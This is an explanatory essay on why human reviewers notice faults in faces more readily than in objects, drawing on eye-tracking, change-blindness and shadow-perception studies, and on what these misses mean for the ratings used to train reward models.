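# Why people spot errors in faces first, and what human review of AI output misses

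## How people look at a picture and how they rate AI output

Companies that build systems to generate images, video and text rely partly on human reviewers to find faults in the output. Visible faults in images and video are called artifacts, and reviewers find some much more readily than others. One possible explanation is that reviewers inspect faces and bodies closely and only glance at the rest of the picture, since people looking at a scene spend a large share of their time on faces. Similarly, a reader may judge a written answer by its tone and length without checking the facts.

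*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) includes a generated photograph of a person with a tennis racket. The face and body have no obvious fault, but the racket is lopsided, its strings are slack, and the pattern on the shirt breaks up into irregular shapes. Faults like these, in an object or its use, are called functional implausibilities, while faults in the body, such as an extra finger or misaligned eyes, are called anatomical implausibilities. When members of the public judged whether the photograph was real or AI-generated, 54% of their answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

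A reviewer who passed this picture may never have looked at the racket, or may have glanced at it, seen a racket and moved on. The reviewer may also have noticed the strings and decided they were too minor to count. The 54% figure doesn't show which of these happened, and some of the people who answered correctly may have had reasons unrelated to the racket.

### Where the eyes go

The eye sees fine detail only at the fovea, the centre of the retina, which covers about 2° of the visual field, or a patch roughly two centimetres across on a screen 60 cm away. To inspect a picture, people therefore move their eyes about three times a second. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (Higgins, Leinenger and Rayner, 2014) reports that the pauses between movements, called fixations, last about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Viewers gather useful detail only during fixations.

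Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, compare vision away from the fovea to the perception of a texture. People still perceive the general character of a region but lose the shapes and exact positions of single objects, especially when other objects crowd around them. Someone looking at the tennis player's face would probably know that the picture contains a racket, but would have very little information about whether its strings are taut.

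An eye tracker is a camera that records where the gaze falls, often a thousand or more times a second. Researchers outline the parts of a picture and count the fixations, or add up the viewing time, inside each outline. Broda and de Haas (2022), in *Individual differences in looking at persons in scenes*, did this for 103 people who looked freely at 700 everyday scenes for three seconds each. Heads took up on average 21% of the area of a depicted person but drew 69% of the time that viewers spent looking at people. Legs took up 22% of the area and drew 9% of that time, while hands took up only 4% and drew 11%. The pictures were about 30° wide and 22° high, so a single fixation brought roughly 0.5% of the picture onto the fovea, and three seconds of looking covered perhaps 5%.

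Like faces, text strongly attracts the gaze of adults who can read, as Kollenda, Akbari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain*. Garbled lettering on a shop sign is a functional implausibility, yet it sits where many viewers will look, so a division into well-inspected people and neglected objects is too crude. Viewers also differ in how often they look at faces or text first. Among 102 participants, the person most inclined to look at faces first did so about twice as often as the person least inclined, and for text the ratio was nearly five to one.

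Where people look also depends on their task. Higgins and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which Alfred Yarbus showed people a painting by Ilya Repin of a man walking unexpectedly into a family's living room. Viewers who had to work out how long the man had been away looked mostly at the faces. Those who had to judge how well off the family was also looked at the furniture and clothing. Instructions could presumably shift a reviewer's attention in the same way, but only partly. In Flechsenhar and Gamer (2017), *Top-down influence on gaze patterns in the presence of social features*, people looked at heads even though none of the three tasks required them to look at a person. Once they had finished the task, they went back to looking mainly at people. Viewers' beliefs about AI images may also affect where they look. Matthew Groh, one of Kamali's co-authors, says in Kellogg Insight's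 *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* that people often just check the hands for extra fingers.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention. The two usually move together, although attention shifts to the next spot slightly before the eyes do. A more serious limitation is that people can look straight at something and fail to notice it. In *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn*, Levin, Seiffert and colleagues (2018) showed 80 students software tutorials and warned them that some details on the screen, such as a set of icons, would change. The students missed 43% of the changes. Their gaze had rested on both the old and the new version for at least 167 milliseconds in 60% of the misses and 56% of the changes they caught, so meeting that minimum hardly predicted whether they noticed a change. They did notice more changes when they looked longer at the new version.

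Reviewers also cannot reliably say afterwards what they have checked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

### Three kinds of miss

The vocabulary for sorting misses comes from radiology. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that can be a sign of cancer, and divided the nodules they missed into three groups:

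- A search error is a miss in which the reader never looked at the nodule.
- A recognition error is a miss in which the reader looked at it, but it did not register as abnormal.
- A decision error is a miss in which the reader noticed the spot and then dismissed it.

An eye tracker cannot detect recognition, so Kundel and his colleagues inferred it from how long the clinician's gaze stayed near the nodule. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019), a miss counted as a recognition error if the gaze stayed within 2.8° of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects that different abnormalities take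 different lengths of time to recognise, so a single cut-off will misclassify some recognition and decision errors. The cut-off does not affect the figure for search errors, and in the other 70% or so of misses the clinician's eyes had reached the nodule.

The same scheme can describe a reviewer of generated images, and it can be written as a product:

chance of reporting a fault = chance of looking at it × chance of recognising it once seen × chance of reporting it once recognised

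As an invented example, suppose 50% of reviewers look at the racket with the slack strings, 40% of those who look see something wrong with the strings, and 90% of those who see it report it. Of 100 reviewers, 50 make a search error, 30 make a recognition error, 2 make a decision error and 18 report the fault (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18). If an instruction got every reviewer to look at the racket and the other two rates stayed the same, 36 would report the fault and 64 would still miss it or let it through. The number who let the picture through would fall by less than a quarter, from 82 to 64, so uneven looking explains only part of the problem in this example.

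Real data fit the formula fairly well. Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015) added 157 artificial nodules to lung scans and tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists, though they measured recognition and decision together as one factor (*Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*). One radiologist's gaze passed near 100 of the 157 nodules (0.64), and the radiologist reported 47 of those 100 (0.47). The detection rate was therefore 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30, the lowest in the group. The formula also assumes that nobody reports a fault without having looked near it, which held for all but 2 of 992 correct detections. This assumption may hold less well for large faults, which viewers can notice in their peripheral vision.

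### Hits, false alarms and d′

A reviewer who rejects every picture will never miss a fault, so a count of faults found means little without a count of false alarms. The hit rate is the share of faulty pictures that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound pictures that the reviewer flags. *Beyond detection rate* describes the standard way of thinking about the two. Every picture, sound or faulty, gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong, and the reviewer flags the picture when that evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

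The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") separates the reviewer's ability from the threshold. It is the distance between the average evidence from faulty pictures and the average evidence from sound ones, in units of the spread that the two have in common. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula, in which H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve:

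d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A suspicious reviewer might flag 80% of faulty pictures and 40% of sound ones, while a lenient reviewer flags 60% and 20%. The suspicious reviewer finds more faults, but d′ is about 1.1 for both. They tell faulty pictures from sound ones equally well and differ only in how much evidence they need before flagging one. A reviewer at chance level flags faulty and sound pictures equally often and has a d′ of zero, whatever their threshold.

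In the experiment, 54% of participants correctly called the tennis photograph fake, while about 26% of responses to real photographs wrongly called them fake. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7 for the tennis photograph, against about 1.3 for the generated pictures as a whole. The 0.7 is rough because it sets one picture against an average over many, but it suggests that people were picking up something from the photograph and that "no better than a coin" is too harsh.

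To estimate how often people guess, experimenters include catch trials, in which there is nothing to find. Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, showed ten people pairs of portraits, one after the other. In 100 pairs something had changed, such as a hat or a pair of glasses, and in 40 nothing had. On average people reported a change in 73 of the 100 and correctly named it in 60. In the other 13 they seemed to sense a change that they could not identify. But judging by their false alarms on the unchanged pairs, guessing would account for 8.7 of these, which leaves about 4, so the effect is real but only a third of its apparent size. A reviewer may likewise reject a picture because it feels wrong, without being able to point to the fault.

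### From ratings to a trained model

Reviewers' judgements also help to shape the next model. In preference annotation, a person compares two outputs for the same request and records which is better. Developers collect a large number of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every output a score. In the usual design, the probability that people prefer output A, with score a, to output B, with score b, depends only on the difference between the scores:

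P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Suppose two pictures are identical except that the racket strings are taut in one and slack in the other. Raters who notice the fault choose the taut version, and everyone else picks at random. If 18% notice, the invented figure from above, the taut version wins 59% of the comparisons and the reward model learns a score difference of about 0.36. If 73% noticed a fault, as they might with an extra finger, the picture without it would win about 86% of the time and the difference would be nearly 1.9. So a fault that most raters miss still affects the reward model, but in this example only about a fifth as much as one that most raters notice. Real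 pairs always differ in other ways too, and a more attractive face or better light could easily outweigh such a small effect.

### The chain of claims

All this suggests an account of how slack strings might survive both review and training. It has four links:

1. People look more at faces, and at some parts of bodies, than at the rest of a picture.
2. Because they look more there, they find more of the faults there.
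3. Reviewers therefore miss faults in peripheral content, which means whatever lies away from the main subject, wherever it happens to fall in the field of view.
4. Models that developers train on reviewers' approval therefore go on producing those faults.

Broda and de Haas's eye tracking shows where people look, but they used ordinary photographs with no errors to find, so their results cannot show that people find more errors where they look more. People might notice a distorted face mainly because they know exactly what a face should look like, whereas few could describe a racket's stringing from memory. If so, reviewers miss errors in the racket because they don't recognize them, and telling reviewers to look at it would help only those who know rackets. The cleanest test is to plant an error at a known place in the picture and record where each person looks.

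Findings about ordinary viewers may also not apply to reviewers, who often have instructions and more than three seconds to look. The viewers of Repin's painting looked at the furniture once they had a reason to. Human approval is also only one influence on a model's training. An image model learns from real photographs too, in which racket strings are taut, so a fault may disappear even if no rater ever noticed it. Other faults may persist despite low ratings from every rater because the model cannot yet draw the thing properly.

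A chatbot's answer has no face to attract the eye, but its surface features might play a similar part. These are the properties that a reader can judge without checking the content, such as length, confidence or layout. A rater could skip the paragraph that contains a false statement, read the statement without realising it is false, or notice the error and still prefer the answer because it is clearer than the other one. Although these three kinds of miss apply to text as well as pictures, the evidence about faces does not, so any claim that raters neglect some parts of an answer needs support from studies of people reading.

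## Changes to people and to objects in photographs

To test whether people find more where they look more, experimenters can alter one thing in an ordinary photograph and time how long viewers take to find the change. Because the experimenters choose what changes and where, they can compare how well viewers find changes to people and to objects. Neither version of the photograph contains anything wrong, so this doesn't test how well viewers find faults.

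Barzy, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Are social interactions preferentially attended in real-world scenes?*, used 72 photographs of people in places such as parks and restaurants. They erased an object, such as a bench or a signpost, from 24 of them, a person who was alone from another 24, and a person who was interacting with somebody from the remaining 24. Viewers overlooked missing people less often than missing objects, and found them sooner.

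### The flicker method

When something vanishes from view, people normally notice at once, because the change produces a brief signal of movement that draws their attention to the spot. The flicker method hides that signal. In these experiments each trial ran as follows:

1. The original photograph appeared for 300 ms.
2. The screen went blank for 100 ms.
3. The edited photograph appeared for 300 ms.
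4. The two versions went on alternating for up to 30 seconds, or until the participant pressed the space bar to report a change.
5. The photograph reappeared under a grid of nine numbered regions, and the participant typed the number of the region that had changed, or 0 for no change.

The blank between the two pictures makes the whole screen flicker, so the movement doesn't show viewers where the change is. They have to search the picture part by part and compare each part with what was there a moment earlier. They can take a surprisingly long time to see changes that look obvious afterwards. Psychologists call this failure change blindness.

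Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, introduced the method with 48 colour photographs and blanks of 80 ms. Without the blanks, viewers found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average. The researchers had five other people briefly describe each scene, and counted a thing as being of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it and of marginal interest if nobody did. With the blanks, viewers took 4.7 seconds to find changes to things of central interest and 10.9 seconds for things of marginal interest, although the marginal changes covered about a fifth more area. For example, they took 2.6 seconds to see that a helicopter had moved in one scene, but 10.4 seconds to see that a railing behind some people had moved roughly as far in another.

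The railing was easy enough to see, but without a hint viewers got to marginal details like it late. In a further experiment, a word on the screen named part of the scene before each trial. When the word always named the part that would change, viewers became much faster, and the gap between central and marginal changes shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Objects can also be of central interest, as the helicopter is. Someone describing the photograph of the tennis player would very likely mention the racket, but hardly anyone would mention the pattern on the shirt. If central interest decides where viewers look, they should look at the racket fairly soon, so they must miss its slack strings for some other reason than not looking there.

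### A missing person and a missing bench

Barzy and colleagues compared people with objects directly. Experiment 1 had 50 participants and used the photographs with a missing lone person or a missing object. Experiment 2 had 49 new participants and replaced the lone people with people who were interacting. About half of the participants in each experiment saw every photograph upside down. The times below are averages for correctly located changes, and the percentages are the share of changes that participants located.

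| What disappeared | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Lone person (Experiment 1) | 4,176 ms, 91.3% | 5,222 ms, 88.5% |
| Object (Experiment 1) | 4,907 ms, 84.3% | 5,029 ms, 87.7% |
| Interacting person (Experiment 2) | 4,504 ms, 89.9% | 5,827 ms, 88.8% |
| Object (Experiment 2) | 5,074 ms, 82.6% | 4,749 ms, 88.5% |

Turning a photograph upside down makes its contents harder to recognise, especially faces and bodies, but does not change its colours, edges or contrasts, or the size of the thing that disappears and its distance from the centre. If viewers had found missing people sooner because people wore brighter colours than benches, or stood out more sharply from the background, they should still have found them sooner in inverted scenes. In Experiment 1, they did not. Participants found missing objects about 0.2 seconds sooner than missing people in these scenes, but that difference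 was well within chance, and accuracy was about the same for both. Inversion added a second to the time they needed to find missing people and made no reliable difference for objects. The advantage for people therefore seems to depend on recognising them as people.

In Experiment 2, viewers who saw the photographs upside down found missing objects more than a second faster than missing people. The objects in that set may have been easier to spot from their visual features alone. But inversion hinders the recognition of bodies more than of objects such as benches, so the upside-down results are not a neutral baseline, and adding the two differences would not give the true effect.

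A third experiment, with 85 participants, compared changes to lone people with changes to interacting people. Viewers found changes to lone people slightly faster, in 3.3 seconds rather than 3.6. The gap was about the same when the photographs were upside down, which suggests some visual difference between the two sets. The average time for upright scenes was 3.1 seconds, down from more than 4 seconds for changes to people in the first two experiments. Participants may have learned to check only the people, since every change in this experiment involved a person. But more than half of the participants came from a different pool of volunteers, so the comparison is loose.

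### How large the advantage is

Each cycle of the flicker, with both photographs and both blanks, lasts 800 ms. In Experiment 1, viewers of the upright scenes needed a little over five cycles to find a missing person and about six to find a missing object. On average, they found about 22 of the 24 missing people and about 20 of the 24 missing objects. The difference in time was 0.48 standard deviations and the difference in accuracy was 0.68, which researchers usually call medium-sized effects.

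Participants failed to locate 8.7% of the missing people and 15.7% of the missing objects, nearly twice the rate. For a company whose reviewers pass thousands of pictures a day, this ratio matters more than the difference of seven percentage points. The true miss rates are probably higher for both, because Barzy and colleagues replaced six participants who had found fewer than half of the changes.

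An older experiment found a much wider gap. New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, showed students 70 scenes in which the change involved a person, an animal, a plant, a movable object or a fixed one such as a windmill. The students detected 89% of the changes to people and animals and 66% of the rest. Guessing cannot explain this, since they reported a change in only about 3 to 5% of the trials without one. However, they could end a trial at any time by reporting no change, and a third of the trials had none, so giving up early made sense. Participants in Barzy's experiments were told to keep looking until the pictures timed out.

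The advantage for people and animals seems to shrink considerably as viewers search for longer. After 3.5 to 4 seconds, the detection rate among students in New's study was 33 to 37 percentage points higher for changes to people and animals than for other changes. By the end of the trials, the gap had narrowed to 21 to 25 points. A reviewer who gives each picture a few seconds would presumably show a stronger bias towards people than one who searches until satisfied.

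### Whether the scene or the target makes the difference

In both sets of experiments, the people and the objects disappeared from different photographs. Photographers tend to place whatever interests them in an uncluttered spot, where a viewer might find anything quickly. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, tested this by replacing each animal in 24 of New's photographs with an object in exactly the same place. A pram replaced a dog in a back street, and an anchor replaced a fish.

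The researchers replicated the original result with the original photographs. Viewers found changes to animals in 2.7 seconds and changes to objects, in their own photographs, in 4.2 seconds. But viewers also took 2.7 seconds to find the pram, the anchor and the other objects that replaced the animals. The 1.5-second difference therefore came from the photographs and had little to do with the animals. In artificial scenes that the researchers assembled from cut-out pictures, exchanging the targets even reversed the result, so that viewers found objects faster than animals.

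The test with real photographs has a weakness. Other participants thought the substitutes fitted their scenes less well than the animals, and things that look out of place attract attention. For the eight substitutes that fitted best, viewers took 3.2 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds for the animals in the same spots. That difference is not statistically significant, but with so few pictures the data are also consistent with a lead of nearly 0.6 seconds for animals, which is close to the advantage that Barzy and colleagues found for people.

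Hagen and Laeng did not try the exchange with human targets. Their objection still applies to Barzy's photographs, but less strongly, because the advantage disappeared when those photographs were turned upside down. When Hagen and Laeng inverted New's larger set of 96 photographs, viewers still found the animals more than a second faster, so something other than the pictures' content must have helped. Inversion is an imperfect check, because it also disrupts viewers' sense of the layout, such as where the ground is and what the photographer was aiming at. A cleaner experiment would make a person disappear in one version of a scene and a bench disappear from the same spot in another.

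In *Changing Faces*, Ro, Russell and Lavie (2001) avoided the problem by using separate pictures instead of scenes. They arranged six around the centre of a screen: a face, some food, a piece of clothing, a musical instrument, an appliance and a plant. On half of the trials, one picture changed into another of the same kind, such as one face into another or a toaster into a fan. Viewers noticed a new face faster than any other change and missed it less often. They were unaware of this, and rated faces the second hardest of the six categories.

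The advantage for faces disappeared when the pictures were upside down, as it did for Barzy and colleagues. It reversed when only one picture at a time flickered on the screen. Viewers were then slower with faces than with anything else, because the faces all belonged to women and had similar shapes, so they looked more alike than a toaster and a fan. People were evidently no better at comparing two faces than two appliances, but they got to the face sooner when other things competed for their attention. By this reasoning, people should be more likely to notice a faulty racket in a photograph of an empty court than in one where a player is holding it.

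Ro's displays always showed one face among five other items, which may have been enough to make the face stand out. *Change detection in the flicker paradigm* reports that when one object appeared among several faces, viewers noticed changes to the object more readily, so the advantage went to whichever item was the odd one out. This is unlikely to explain Barzy's result, because those photographs typically showed several people and a missing person was rarely the only one.

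### Where people look in scenes with people

Flicker experiments infer attention from how quickly people notice a change, while eye trackers measure where people look, and they show that viewers look at people early. In *Preferential Processing of Social Features and Their Interplay with Physical Saliency*, End and Gamer (2017) had 31 people look freely at 160 scenes for ten seconds each. In the half of the scenes that included people, heads covered an average of 2% of the picture and bodies another 9%. Relative to the area of each region, viewers looked at heads most and bodies next. The preference for heads was strongest at the second fixation and then gradually declined. Viewers made about 32 fixations in the ten seconds, so they had plenty of time to look at the rest of the scene.

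Part of the pull towards people in a picture seems involuntary. In *Orienting towards social features in naturalistic scenes is reflexive*, Rösler, End and Gamer (2017) showed viewers scenes for 200 ms, about as long as one fixation, and the first eye movement still went to people more often than chance would predict. According to *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, viewers who have to pick out an animal can start moving their eyes towards it within 120 to 130 ms. The paper also cites an experiment in which people's eyes strayed to faces when they had been told to look at vehicles.

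*Human faces capture attention and attract first saccades without longer fixation* describes a search task with pictures of faces, bodies, dogs, chairs and other things. Faces attracted the first eye movement but did not hold the gaze any longer, so a viewer who has glanced at a face may know little about it. When people look at a scene freely, they return to the faces often, and the total of these looks, more than the first one, probably gives them a chance to see small faults.

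Text also attracts people's gaze, though less strongly than faces do. Cerf, Frady and Koch found in *Faces and text attract gaze independent of the task* that, after allowing for size and position, people looked at faces 16.6 times as much as at similar regions, and at text 11.1 times as much.

Viewers differ widely around these averages. Among the 103 people in Broda and de Haas's experiment, the tendency to look at eyes varied about tenfold. Such habits are stable. Linka and de Haas (2020), in *OSIEshort*, repeated an earlier study of these habits with 103 participants and found the same consistent differences, and they needed as few as 40 to 100 pictures to measure them. Only the first two seconds of viewing appeared to be informative about these differences. Two reviewers who look quickly at the same picture may therefore inspect rather different parts of it.

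The task also affects where viewers look and how soon. The viewers of Repin's painting looked at the furniture when the question required it. End and Gamer (2019), in *Task instructions can accelerate the early preference for social features*, found that viewers looked at people even sooner when asked to spot them as fast as possible. So during free viewing, viewers look at people quickly but not as quickly as they could, which leaves some room for choice.

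### Why people come first

Visual contrast is the simplest explanation for why viewers look at people in pictures, and the easiest to test, but it cannot be the main reason. A saliency map is a computed estimate of how much each part of a picture stands out in colour, brightness and the direction of its edges. End and Gamer (2017) calculated one for every scene and chose pictures in which other regions stood out more than the people did. Viewers still looked more at heads and bodies than at those regions, and the maps predicted gaze less well when a scene contained people. Birmingham (2009) likewise found that saliency was a poor explanation for why viewers look at the eyes of people in a scene. Contrast does play some part, since the very first fixation tended to land on a more conspicuous spot than later ones.

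New and colleagues proposed that people inherited this priority from hunter-gatherers, for whom other people and animals were opportunities and dangers that could change course in a fraction of a second. Human attention would therefore have evolved to keep checking on them, whatever else a person was doing. The researchers' best evidence is a comparison with vehicles, which modern students have to watch every day to stay alive. The students missed about 36% of changes to vehicles but under 10% of changes to people and animals. All the students found a small grey elephant that blended into its background, while only 72% found a bright red minivan in a similar setting.

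But the photographs of the vehicles and animals came from the set on which Hagen and Laeng based their objection, and later results have been mixed. In *Chasing Animals With Split Attention*, Hagen, Espeseth and Laeng (2018) asked people to track several moving pictures at once. An inherited tendency to monitor living things should make animals easier to track, but they found no substantial benefit for animals. In one visual search experiment in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, viewers found mammals faster than objects but did no better with other animals than with objects. An instinct for watching whatever moves by itself should also cover birds and insects, so perhaps people respond to features such as fur and four limbs. *Social relevance drives viewing behavior independent of low-level salience in rhesus macaques* reports that monkeys also prefer to look at social content. This fits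 an inherited bias, although monkeys may have learned the preference from a lifetime of watching one another.

Practice could produce a similar pull, and text is the clearest example. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a bias towards it, but it draws the gaze nearly as strongly as faces do. According to *Protracted development of gaze behaviour*, the share of looking that goes to text keeps rising until people are in their twenties, long after they have learned to read. New and colleagues argue that practice cannot explain their results, because students have seen far more people than elephants but were no faster at detecting changes to people. However, the students detected more of the changes to people than to animals in two of three experiments, and skill may level off with much less exposure than they have had to people.

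Another possibility is that viewers look at people because people are informative. Faces show what someone feels or is attending to, and a description of a photograph usually begins with who is in it. Two results count against the simplest version of this idea. New and colleagues had other students rate how interesting each target was, and the ratings no longer predicted detection once the researchers controlled for whether the target was a person or animal. In Barzy's third experiment, a person in conversation was no easier to find than a person standing alone, though the conversation presumably gives a viewer more information about the scene. Neither result is decisive. The people and animals in New's photographs also tended to be the more interesting targets, with a correlation of 0.60, and a rating of interest is a rough measure of information.

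The evidence does not show whether the bias towards people is inherited or learned over a lifetime of looking. It is clearer on what matters to a reviewer's work. People draw attention quickly and partly involuntarily, the effect depends on the viewer recognising what is there, and experience can make something as artificial as print draw attention just as strongly.

### Noticing a change and noticing a fault

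In the flicker experiments, a photograph can look plausible both before and after a change, as when a bench disappears from a park. To find the change, viewers need to remember what was there a moment ago, but they don't need to know how a bench should look. A reviewer of a generated image has no earlier version and can judge it only by what they know about how such things should look. The flicker experiments are therefore mainly evidence of how likely someone is to look at a fault, and much less of how likely they are to recognise it.

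Flicker times show only indirectly where people look. In *Picture Changes During Blinks: Looking Without Seeing and Seeing Without Looking*, O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues changed parts of a scene whenever the viewer blinked, and recorded the viewer's gaze. Viewers sometimes missed changes they were looking at and noticed others they weren't looking at. When a participant in Barzy's experiments failed to find a missing bench, it could have been a search error or a recognition error, and it is impossible to tell which without an eye tracker.

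The changes were also large. A whole person or bench disappeared, whereas a typical fault in a generated image is a wrong detail in a person or object that is otherwise in place. Checking that a bench is still there doesn't require counting its legs. Participants also knew that most trials contained a change, and they had half a minute to find it. Reviewers looking for small faults in the same objects would probably score below the participants' 84% for objects.

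For faces, however, a change between two pictures could be harder to notice than an error in one. Swapping one normal face for another is a subtle change. In *Beauty Hinders Attention Switch in Change Detection*, Chen, Liu and Nakabayashi (2012) found that viewers watching four faces at once were more likely to miss a swap when the old and new faces were alike. A distorted face differs from every normal face the viewer has seen, so it may be easy to notice without a second picture.

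Preference annotation is closer to the flicker task because annotators have two pictures to compare. If the pictures differed only in the strings of the racket, an annotator could find the fault by looking for the difference, then decide which version was right. But two pictures generated for the same request usually differ almost everywhere, so looking for differences doesn't single out the strings, and the annotator has to judge each racket on its own.

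## Distorted faces and impossible shadows

A reviewer who looks at a fault still has to recognise it as one, and the flicker experiments could not test this step. Other researchers have shown people pictures with something wrong in them, told them what to judge and let them look for as long as they liked. Even then, people missed many faults. They also caught some faults in the background and missed some changes to faces, so whether a fault is in a person or an object doesn't explain the results.

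### The Thatcher illusion

In 1980 the psychologist Peter Thompson took a photograph of Margaret Thatcher and turned just the eyes and mouth upside down. The result looks grotesque upright, but when the whole picture is upside down, most viewers see a fairly ordinary face. The fault has the same size and contrast in both views, so neither size nor contrast can explain why people notice it in one and hardly at all in the other.

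In the upside-down picture, the eyes and mouth are the right way up for the viewer, and each looks normal on its own. Only their relation to the rest of the face is wrong. People are very good at judging that relation in an upright face and much worse in an upside-down one.

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) measured the illusion with 140 photographs of faces. Software flipped the eyes and mouth in each photograph and blended the edges into the skin. Participants saw one picture at a time and rated how natural it looked, from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). Each participant rated 35 faces upright and 35 others upside down, each in both its original and altered versions.

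The effect of the alteration is the rating of the original minus the rating of the altered version. Fukiage divided the average effect by the standard deviation, which measures how much the effect varied across all the picture pairs in the task. In these units, the effect was 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones, so turning the faces upside down reduced the effect by about 60%.

The effect on inverted faces was still well above zero, probably because the instructions told participants that the eyes and mouth might have been altered. A person who knows this can check whether the mouth is the right way up even if the face looks normal. Viewers who weren't told would presumably notice less.

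### Lighting faults that people catch and tolerate

Other participants in the same study judged computer-generated scenes of simple objects on a floor, with 96 scenes for each of three kinds of lighting fault. In the first kind, two objects swapped shadows, and in the second they swapped reflections. In the third, the middle of three objects was mirrored, so the light seemed to fall on it from the wrong side. Participants were told which kind of fault to judge and had no time limit. The average effect was 1.61 for reflections, 1.07 for shadows and 0.87 for the direction of light.

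Comparing these numbers with the 2.73 for upright faces does not establish that people are far more sensitive to faults in faces, because the standard deviation comes from a different set of pictures in each task, so the units differ. The only difference in raw ratings that Fukiage gives is for the direction of light, where altered scenes scored 0.996 points lower than originals on the five-point scale. One lighting unit is therefore about 1.14 points, which makes the average effect roughly 1.2 points for shadows and 1.8 for reflections. The same conversion isn't possible for faces because there is no raw rating to base it on.

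Within the lighting task, the units are the same throughout, and the faults differed enormously:

| Fault | Effect in lighting units | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot with the shadow of a teapot facing another way | 1.46 | 1.7 |
| Knotted ring with the shadow of one facing another way | −0.08 and 0.01 | 0 |
| Model cow with a shadow that clearly doesn't fit its outline | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| Model cow with a wrong shadow that nearly fits its outline | 0.17 | 0.2 |
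| Sphere lit from the wrong side | 1.81 | 2.1 |
| Knotted ring lit from the wrong side | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cube with a reflection of a slightly different colour | 1.73 | 2.0 |
| Cube with a reflection of the opposite colour | 2.25 | 2.6 |

A teapot's shadow should show the spout and handle on the matching sides. A knotted ring has no such landmarks, and few people could predict its shadow, so participants rated the wrong shadow as natural as the right one. Wrong shadows had an effect of 1.73 when their edges were sharp, but only 0.40 when their edges were blurred. Participants objected to a reflection whose colour was shifted a twentieth of the way round the colour wheel almost as much as to one in the opposite colour.

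For all these figures, Fukiage excluded participants whose ratings didn't broadly agree with those of the others, a common precaution against people who click at random. This removed 12% of participants from the face task and about a fifth from the shadow and reflection groups, but 36 of the 52 who judged the direction of light. Those 36 rated the altered scenes only 0.05 points lower than the originals. There is no obvious reason why this group would have had more careless people, so most of the 36 were probably trying but couldn't see the fault. With all 52 included, the average effect falls from one point to about a third of a point.

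The study's main purpose was to compare people with image and video generators. Fukiage added noise to each picture and measured how well 25 generators could predict what was underneath. Larger errors on an altered picture mean that it fits less well with the patterns the generator learned in training. In most of the generators, the errors rose more for upright faces than for inverted ones. In those that agreed best with people about lighting, the errors also rose more for the teapot's shadow than for the knotted ring's. For faces, even some models that had not been trained on human preferences agreed closely with people. A generator could therefore draw an impossible shadow because it never learned from its training pictures that such shadows are wrong, whatever raters think of the result. Deleting a shadow altogether even made the picture easier for the generators to predict, probably because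 it was simpler.

### A lamppost with the wrong shadow

A simple geometric test can reveal impossible shadows. A straight line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light source. In a picture of a sunlit street, all such lines must meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame. If the line from one object misses that point, that object's shadow is impossible.

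In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can spot these errors in realistic computer-generated city scenes. In Experiment 1, 102 volunteers each judged four scenes online. In two of them, the researchers had replaced one lamppost's shadow with the shadow it would cast if the light were 800 metres further to the left or right. The other shadows were correct, and there were enough of them to work out where the light was.

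Participants were shown which object to check. Each scene first appeared almost entirely greyed out, with only the lamppost visible inside a red ellipse. After four seconds the rest of the scene appeared, and a yellow dot still marked the base of the lamppost. Participants knew that a single light lit the scene and that they had to decide whether the lamppost's shadow was consistent with the others. They had done a practice trial and could take as long as they wanted.

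Participants identified only 46% of the inconsistent shadows and wrongly rejected 25% of the consistent ones. Overall, 61% of their answers were correct, against 50% for guessing. If people who saw nothing wrong in an inconsistent scene guessed "inconsistent" as often as they did for a consistent one, only about 28% really saw the error ((0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75).

The researchers report a d′ of 0.41, but the formula z(H) − z(F) gives 0.57 for these percentages. The lower figure probably comes from calculating d′ for each participant and then averaging. A participant who saw only two scenes of each kind could easily have a hit rate of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A standard correction avoids this by adding half a response to the number of scenes flagged and one to the number of scenes shown, which gives 0.41 here. The 0.57 is the better figure to compare with the rough 0.7 for the photograph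 of the tennis player, though both are low.

Participants were also somewhat reluctant to call a shadow wrong, so some may have suspected an error and dismissed the suspicion, which would be a decision error. But being more suspicious would not have helped them much. With a d′ of 0.57 and no bias toward either answer, they would have caught about 61% of the impossible shadows and rejected 39% of the correct ones.

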